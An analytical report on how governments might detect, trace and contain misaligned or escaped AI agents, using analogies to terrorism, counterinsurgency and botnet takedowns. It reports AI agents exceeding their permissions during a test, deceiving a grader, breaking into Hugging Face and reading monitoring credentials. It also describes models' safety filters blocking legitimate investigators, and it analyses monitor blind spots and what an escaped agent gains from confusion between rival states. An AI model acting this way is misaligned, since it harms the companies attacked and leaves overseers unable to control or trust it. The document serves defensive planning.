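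The setting was also artificial in ways that could matter. Nobody played China, so no one could misread the American response and escalate. Participants got the correct answer after a week, whereas the Olympics case took a month to resolve technically and years to reach a court. Two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, many from RAND itself, while real officials would face angry voters, exhausted staff and leaders with fixed opinions. Smith and colleagues presented the results as a first look and planned further runs with more developed options.

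### Small conflicts that draw in great powers

Small armed groups have sometimes brought large states into conflict. In June 1914, a handful of young conspirators assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The assassins had help from Serbian officers, and many of Austria-Hungary's leaders already wanted to attack Serbia. Without that desire and the alliances behind each side, the murder would probably have led to a diplomatic crisis at most.

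The danger persists between states with nuclear weapons. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. RAND's fictional attack had the same death toll. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. Two weeks later India struck targets in Pakistan in response, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

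Kempkey and colleagues break the risk of a small conflict growing into a great-power war into four terms:

expected great-power wars = conflicts × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × share that nobody defuses

Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, close to the 61 that researchers recorded in 2024. Suppose also that one in ten draws in great powers on opposing sides, and that one in ten of those becomes a dangerous confrontation. If governments defuse 99 percent of these confrontations, the formula gives 0.006 great-power wars a year, or one in about 170 years. If they defuse only 95 percent, it gives one in about 33 years. Apart from the number of conflicts, these figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the share of confrontations that governments defuse.

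The Cold War's record is weak reassurance. The chance of getting through 45 years without a great-power war would be about 76 percent at the lower rate and still 26 percent at the higher one, so we cannot tell from one peaceful period which rate was the true one. Kempkey and colleagues cite other signs that the pressure was high. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41 percent of the time.

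They attribute the peaceful outcome to the fact that governments had hours to decide, had spent decades building ways to talk to each other, and recognised one another's nuclear red lines. AI could weaken these safeguards. Autonomous weapons could attack the wrong target and leave less time to decide, and false information could make it harder to know what had happened.

There are good arguments that using proxies can instead help avoid great-power war. It can let a state pursue limited aims without fighting its rival directly, as in the Cold War. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and tensions with the West rose far more sharply when it invaded openly in 2022. AI might also improve early warning. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that proxy conflicts are "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, though the increase may be small.

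### A channel for AI incidents

RAND's participants had wanted a channel to China, and the two governments have since taken a step towards one. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

A channel saves time, which reduces the harm from waiting in the rule above, but it can't by itself show whether a message is true. If an AI agent running on Chinese computers attacked American hospitals, China could say that it had lost control of the agent, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Kydd and Walter start from this problem, that words alone can't convince an opponent because lying is so easy.

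To be convincing, a message would have to come with an action that a guilty government would not want to take. China might give American investigators the agent's records, or shut down the data centre it was using. The United States would have to do the same if the agent came from an American laboratory. Both governments would be reluctant, because the records could reveal military secrets or valuable technology. They are more likely to cooperate if they agree before a crisis on what evidence each side will share.

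### What an AI agent could gain from confusion

A misaligned AI agent has no population behind it, so it would have little to gain from provocation as Kydd and Walter describe it. More than a billion people use AI, and many would resent a government that shut down services they depend on, but that resentment would give them no reason to help an escaped agent unless the agent could persuade them that their interests were the same. Spoiling and outbidding also rely on political relationships that the agent lacks. Intimidation would suit an agent better, because it requires only frightened people and a government that seems unable to protect them.

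People who misuse AI are in a different position. A militant group with a real constituency can still benefit from a brutal government response, and AI might help it publicise the government's abuses or invent some. But a government that does not know how few people are behind an AI-assisted attack may respond as if to a much larger enemy, and such a response can endanger the group's leaders, as it did al-Qaeda's.

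Confusion between rival states could help even an AI agent that has no supporters. Removing its copies from machines in many countries would take cooperation, and governments that suspect each other of the attack will not share what they know. If the number of copies doubled every week, four weeks of mutual accusation would leave 16 times as many to remove. Actual growth might be much slower because machines and money are hard to obtain, but the agent would benefit from any delay.

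An AI could start a war without planning to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and did not choose their target for political reasons. Had a similar search for answers led them into a foreign defence ministry's network, the ministry would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. It might reasonably have suspected the American government and taken an honest denial for a lie. Such an accident requires much less capability than RAND's scenario, since the agents only have to get into the wrong system at a tense moment. Even an agent with reason to protect the power stations and data centres it runs on could start a war this way, because it might not foresee the consequences.

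Mueller and Stewart argue that avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. The advice suits terrorism because most groups stay small, so a government loses little by taking time to find the right people. It suits software that can copy itself less well, because the problem may grow while the government waits. Against such software, a government would need to act quickly in ways that do little damage if it has the wrong culprit, such as isolating a compromised data centre rather than striking a rival state.

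## How states find and dismantle small adversaries

States find the human groups that attack them mostly through police work, which depends heavily on people who notice something and report it. An AI agent has no neighbours or disillusioned comrades who might inform on it, so the methods that have worked best against small groups may not work against it.

### How terrorist groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, 2008) examined 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. At the end of that period, 244 were still active; 136 had splintered, with members moving to other violent groups; and 268 had ended. Jones and Libicki assigned one main cause to each of the 268 endings.

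| Main cause | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politics (the group gave up violence to pursue its aims peacefully) | 114 | 43% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% |

Policing here means police and domestic intelligence services gather information on a group, get informers inside it and arrest its key members. Jones and Libicki think police are better suited to this than soldiers because police are always present in an area and know it well. Armies did better against groups big enough to fight an insurgency, but military force still ended only 19 percent of them. About half of these groups reached a settlement and a quarter won.

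Giving each group a single cause for its end hides how causes interact. Arrests, for example, may persuade a group to negotiate. The data also leave out most groups that police broke up before their first attack, which probably makes policing look less effective than it is. But successful policing can come late. Japanese police dismantled Aum Shinrikyo, one of the book's main examples, quickly once they acted, but only after it had killed people in Matsumoto and Tokyo.

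A conflict with a misaligned AI agent that has no supporters and can't credibly promise to keep a bargain is unlikely to end through politics. Among the 154 groups that ended in other ways, policing ended 107, or 69 percent. A state facing such an agent would therefore depend on policing even more than it does with human groups. The 69 percent isn't a forecast, because some groups that settled might otherwise have kept fighting for decades.

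### Why the police need informers

The leading explanation of why civilians matter so much is the information theory of counterinsurgency. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, starts from the observation that a modern army can easily defeat insurgents it can identify, but struggles to tell them apart from everyone else. Local people often know who the insurgents are, so the outcome depends on whether they choose to inform.

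Their model has three sides. Rebels choose how much violence to use, the government chooses how much to spend on force and on public services, and civilians choose how much to tell the government. In simplified form,

chance that the government controls an area = h(m) × i

where m is the government's military effort, h(m) is the chance that this effort would succeed with full information, and i is the share of their information that civilians pass on. Suppose h(m) is 0.8 and civilians share half of what they know. The government's chance is then 40 percent. If extra troops raise h(m) to 0.9, the chance rises only to 45 percent. If civilians share three-quarters of what they know instead, it rises to 60 percent. And if they share nothing, no number of troops will help.

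Civilians weigh what they would gain from government control against the danger that rebels will punish them for informing. A government can therefore get more information by improving services or protecting informers. Berman, Shapiro and Felter found that small American reconstruction projects in Iraq were associated with less violence, mainly from 2007 on, when more soldiers were living among the population. That timing fits the theory, but many Sunni tribes also changed sides around then, which makes it hard to say how much the projects contributed.

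Studies of failed plots also suggest that the public and routine police work are important in stopping attacks. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) examined 86 plots against targets in the United States between 1999 and 2009, 68 of which were foiled. In more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, the first clue came from the public or from law enforcement. Erik Dahl's *The Plots That Failed* (2011) covered 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over about 25 years. Dahl found that informers, undercover officers, tips and routine police work stopped most of the plots that the authorities thwarted, while analysts who pieced together scattered intelligence stopped far fewer.

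Both studies rely on public cases, so they miss plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. They also include cases in which an informer encouraged people who might never have acted otherwise, which makes informers look more useful than they were.

Mobile phones can help either the state or insurgents. A phone lets a villager report a bomb without being seen with a soldier, but it also lets insurgents coordinate. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann's *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015) found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where the mobile network expanded. But Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach's *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) found that areas of Africa with coverage were more likely to have violent conflict.

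One explanation for the difference is that American forces in Iraq could intercept calls and ran telephone lines for anonymous tips, while many African governments had little ability to do either. Another is that the African study used events from news reports, and journalists hear about more events in places with phones. Weidmann later found that better reporting accounted for part of the link between phones and violence. The Iraq study used military records, which should be less affected by this problem.

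### Removing leaders

Police and armies often try to capture or kill a group's leader, and researchers disagree about how well this works. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 and found that removing leaders seldom destroyed groups that were large, old or religious, and sometimes seemed to help them last. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 groups and found that groups ended sooner if they lost a leader. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not, but the effect shrank as groups aged and disappeared after about 20 years.

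Jordan and Price disagree partly because Jordan asked whether a group became inactive for two years after losing its leader, while Price asked whether the loss shortened the group's life at all. Comparing groups is also difficult because governments try hardest to remove the leaders of the most dangerous ones. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston dealt with this by comparing 118 successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Governments were more likely to win, and violence was more likely to fall, after successful attempts.

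Price argues that terrorist leaders are hard to replace because secrecy and personal loyalty make so much of the organisation depend on them. Copies of an AI model are much easier to replace. After the attack on Hugging Face lost its coordinators, agents running on a different model still found and used material the attackers had left behind. Stopping the best-informed copies would probably give defenders more time, but they would still have to find the other copies and any notes left behind.

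### Who informs on software

The people and companies that come across an AI agent can report it, much as villagers can report rebels. They include the owners of machines it uses, the firms that take its payments, and the people it deceives or hires. Most of them have less to fear from it than a villager has from armed rebels next door. But many won't know what they have seen, and companies may stay silent to protect their reputation or their customers' privacy. The amount of information shared with the state, i in Berman, Shapiro and Felter's model, would therefore depend less on courage and more on whether people notice the agent and what the law requires them to report.

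AI agents could also inform on each other. None of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face did, although a few considered it. A developer could try to train its models to report plans for such attacks, but it is unknown whether copies of a misaligned model would follow that training.

In that attack, software alerted the defender, as an informer might have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used a language model to sort through security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when such work would usually take days.

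But Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after that disclosure. Smith and colleagues had found in RAND's exercises that tracing the attack was one of officials' greatest needs. In this case the developer, which had records and a reason to cooperate, supplied the answer. If an agent had escaped from its developer, there might be nobody with both.

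Bollinger and colleagues drew on 14 expert interviews to identify 12 signs that people outside an AI developer might observe if one of its systems were not under human control. They rated how feasible each sign is to observe and how much it would reveal. The table lists seven of them and adds who would most likely hold the evidence.

| Sign | Feasibility | Value | Who is likely to hold the evidence |
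|---|---|---|---|
| Users publish conversations in which an AI deceives or manipulates | High | High | Anyone, on public platforms |
| A system does far more than its task requires, or uses great skill for a trivial aim | High | High | Its operators or victims |
| Network traffic goes to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Cloud and AI companies |
| A system gives plausible reasons that conceal what it is doing | Medium | High | The institution using it |
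| A system makes unexpected connections or copies itself | Low, or high with regulatory access | High | Cloud and hosting companies |
| Budgets, purchases and official filings show that an institution's AI has exceeded its role | High | Medium | Public bodies |
| An account works continuously at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Online platforms |

Bollinger and colleagues consider the traffic to AI companies the most reliable structural point for detection, because an agent that uses one of the most capable models must send each step of its reasoning through one of a few large providers. But they note that these providers are not the organisations that currently watch for AI risks. In their summary, they describe this traffic as something people can monitor without special powers, but in later chapters they explain that the most useful logs, billing records and network data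 are private. The later chapters are more convincing, and they imply that a state would need laws or agreements to get the data in time.

The ratings are the judgements of a few people. The part on behaviour relies on three interviewees, who all acknowledged that they had no confirmed case of an autonomous rogue attack to test their ideas on. One of the wider group thought comparisons with human attackers restricted analysts more than they helped, because even an unfamiliar Russian hacking group has decades of history that suggest what it wants, while a rogue agent would be "a decontextualised threat". Bollinger and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to an agent that has escaped. A logistics system inside a defence ministry, for example, has a stated purpose, known permissions and a chain of people responsible for it, so investigators can treat it much as they would a suspected employee.

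Searches for rare threats also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers and 100 of them are rogue agents. A test that catches 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The company could reduce false alerts by combining several signs, but each check takes time, and mistakes would cut off paying customers. Bollinger and colleagues report that in computer security, experts' descriptions of known attacks have usually worked better than general searches for unusual behaviour. Such descriptions help defenders once they have studied one case, but are less useful against the first agent of a new kind.

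### Watching from inside the laboratory

Developers can see far more than outsiders, but they also miss attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring that used 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

The monitor missed the same 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, which is worse than an overall catch rate of 50 percent suggests. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of catching an attack on each trial, the chance of missing that attack ten times would be 1 in 1,024, and it would probably have caught all 40 at least once. Running the same monitor more times, or running more copies of it, would do little to catch those 20, though a different kind of monitor might help. The test was designed to be hard,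 so the result does not show what share of ordinary misbehaviour the monitor would miss.

An adversary can also gain access to the tools used to detect it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that while OpenAI's agents were breaking rules inside the company's systems in July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. Police forces have faced a similar problem when criminals bribed officers, but a bribed officer rarely exposes so much at once.

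Companies tightened their controls after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection still lags behind what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. OpenAI's experience partly supports her, although its staff did see some of the agents' activity in May and June and misjudged how serious it was.

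### Deciding that it is an emergency

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tries to make such judgements easier with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of wars and attacks. Its scheme tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Where these appear and how often determines which of six warning levels applies.

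| Level | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm on a large scale |

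The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the scheme would be to apply. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they also harmed a real company, deceived what they believed was a grader and gained unauthorized access, which suggests Level 4. The definitions don't specify whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scheme five months before the attack and took no position on the current level. They acknowledged that AI may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that events may move too fast for people to respond.

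A warning level is also useful only if someone has decided what to do when it rises. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies had no common approach to escalating a risk and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. It recommended that companies write procedures for staff to escalate problems and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents.

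OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring flags an agent's reasoning as dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default could have changed the outcome in June, when staff let the test continue. A government could not copy the rule directly, because a shutdown harms a country much more than a pause harms a company.

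Two members of the US Congress want to give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a company to shut down an AI model, DW reported in July 2026. Such a law would make clear who decides whether to shut a model down. It would work best on models that a company runs on its own machines, and would do much less about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

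### What happens after a botnet takedown

No state has yet had to hunt down an AI that escaped completely. The nearest precedent is the botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked and control remotely. Police and technology companies have been breaking up botnets for well over a decade, often involving courts in several countries.

| Botnet | Takedown | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
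| Rustock | March 2011 | It did not return |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | New versions appeared after this and two later takedowns, until police arrested its operator in 2017 |
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014 | A new version appeared within weeks but stayed much smaller |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Its operators replaced lost servers and carried on into 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | It returned after about ten months |
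| Qakbot | August 2023 | New activity began in under four months, on a smaller scale |

Five of these six came back in some form. They are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and a botnet that returns gets more attention than one that disappears, so the overall rate of return is probably lower. Most of the takedowns still did some good. GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, and its successor never came close to that number. The Emotet takedown gave victims relief for most of a year.

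The Kelihos botnet stopped for good when the man who ran it went to prison. An autonomous agent has no operator to arrest, so police couldn't use the method that worked best. Police have also used botnets' control systems against them, as when they sent computers infected with Emotet an update that deleted it. That worked because the computers obeyed whoever controlled the system. Agents that make their own decisions might not, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes acted on messages without checking who had sent them.

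A simple calculation shows why a partial takedown may not last. If a takedown leaves a fraction f of the network in place, and what is left doubles in size every d days, the network recovers its former size after

d × log₂(1 / f) days

Microsoft said it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it identified as TrickBot's core, or 94 percent. The remaining eight were one-sixteenth of the total, so the network could recover in four doublings, or four weeks if it doubled weekly. Removing 99 percent would delay recovery by less than three more weeks. To make the network shrink steadily, the defenders would have to remove more than half of it in every doubling period, for as long as any of it survived.

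An AI agent's doubling time might be long, because each copy needs money and suitable hardware. That would give defenders more time than they have against a botnet, which can live on almost any home computer. But leftover infections can last for years. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari and colleagues found the Conficker worm still on about a million machines six years after defenders had cut its operators off from them, because the owners had never removed it. Those machines did little harm without instructions, but a forgotten copy of a capable AI agent could do harm without them.

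### Containing an AI that has spread

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a two-step response. The first step is containment, which stops the AI from operating freely by denying it computers, networks, power, factories or robots. The second is to neutralise the threat, which governments should finish before they lift containment, because surviving copies could otherwise start again.

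The right measures depend on the kind of incident. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial incidents, where an AI works against its controllers, he recommends measures that officials deliberately escalate and keep in place. In the mildest cases, these include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More serious cases would justify cutting off networks and computing, and the worst would justify shutting down power and industry, even though doing so would cause catastrophic harm to people.

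Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that a response should work even when they are poor. This is hard to accept for adversarial incidents. Officials have to know roughly how far an AI has spread to choose between isolating a server and blacking out a region, and they have to know it is gone before they restore the power. Adversarial and non-adversarial incidents also overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted to obstacles and broke through security as an adversary would, but they were trying to pass a test. Circuit-breakers help here because they can trip without anyone first working out what an AI is trying to do.

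In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) considers three things the United States might do, alone and at short notice, if containment of an AI had already failed. He assumes the AI has spread worldwide, can survive without human maintenance and threatens catastrophe.

The most destructive would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The planet has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

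(150,000,000 × 0.1) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nobody can be sure this would destroy the right machines, since buildings shield their contents and data centres may be better shielded than most. It could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear states might also mistake the first explosion for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

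A global internet shutdown would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has many redundant routes, controlled by many governments, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. This could be more precise than a shutdown, but nobody has shown that it would work, and the specialised AI might also get out of control.

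Vermeer concludes that none of the three global options he examines is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and put most effort into prevention. His pessimism applies to an AI that is already enormously powerful. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating networks, because they would not reach the whole world. A government facing a small adversary with copies on a few hundred machines would try those measures first.

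### Stronger models and control of hardware

In its 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR doubted that authorities could shut down a population of agents spread across hidden machines. Police have often failed to remove botnets for good, even though botnets are much simpler software, which partly supports that doubt. But METR was describing agents that had already found income and safe places to run. An agent in its first weeks has neither, and Price's results suggest that human groups are also easiest to destroy when they are young.

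Access to better AI gives states an advantage over an escaped agent that they lacked against most botnets. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so a government working with the leading companies should have AI analysts more capable than the agent it is looking for.

Hugging Face found that this advantage can fail in practice. When its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead, which worked well enough and kept stolen passwords inside the company. But investigators would have lost less time if they had arranged access to a suitable model beforehand, and a police force with less expertise than Hugging Face might not have found a substitute.

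The state's other advantage is that the most capable models run on specialised chips, which few companies make and which are used mostly in large data centres. A similarly constrained insurgency would have fighters who could live only in a few thousand registered buildings. If a data centre's owner learns that an AI agent is running there, the owner can switch off the machine without a battle, and usually without harming anyone nearby. This advantage is weaker against models small enough to run on a single processor.

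A state could strengthen its control over chips before an emergency. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to the most advanced AI chips would have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip had it built in. Chips already in use would not have the feature, so the scheme would take years to have much effect. A government or criminal who gained control of the licences could also shut down hospitals and businesses, which makes the system a tempting target.

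For the emergency itself, Gruetzemacher emphasizes preparing society to live through a shutdown, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. He argues that officials will order a shutdown sooner if they know the harm will be manageable. If hospitals can run for a week on their own generators, an official can act on a warning that may turn out to be false, instead of waiting for near-certainty because patients would die within hours of a power cut. Gruetzemacher also thinks such preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover. The first argument requires no assumption about the AI, but this one is more speculative because it assumes that the AI weighs its chances and cares about failing.
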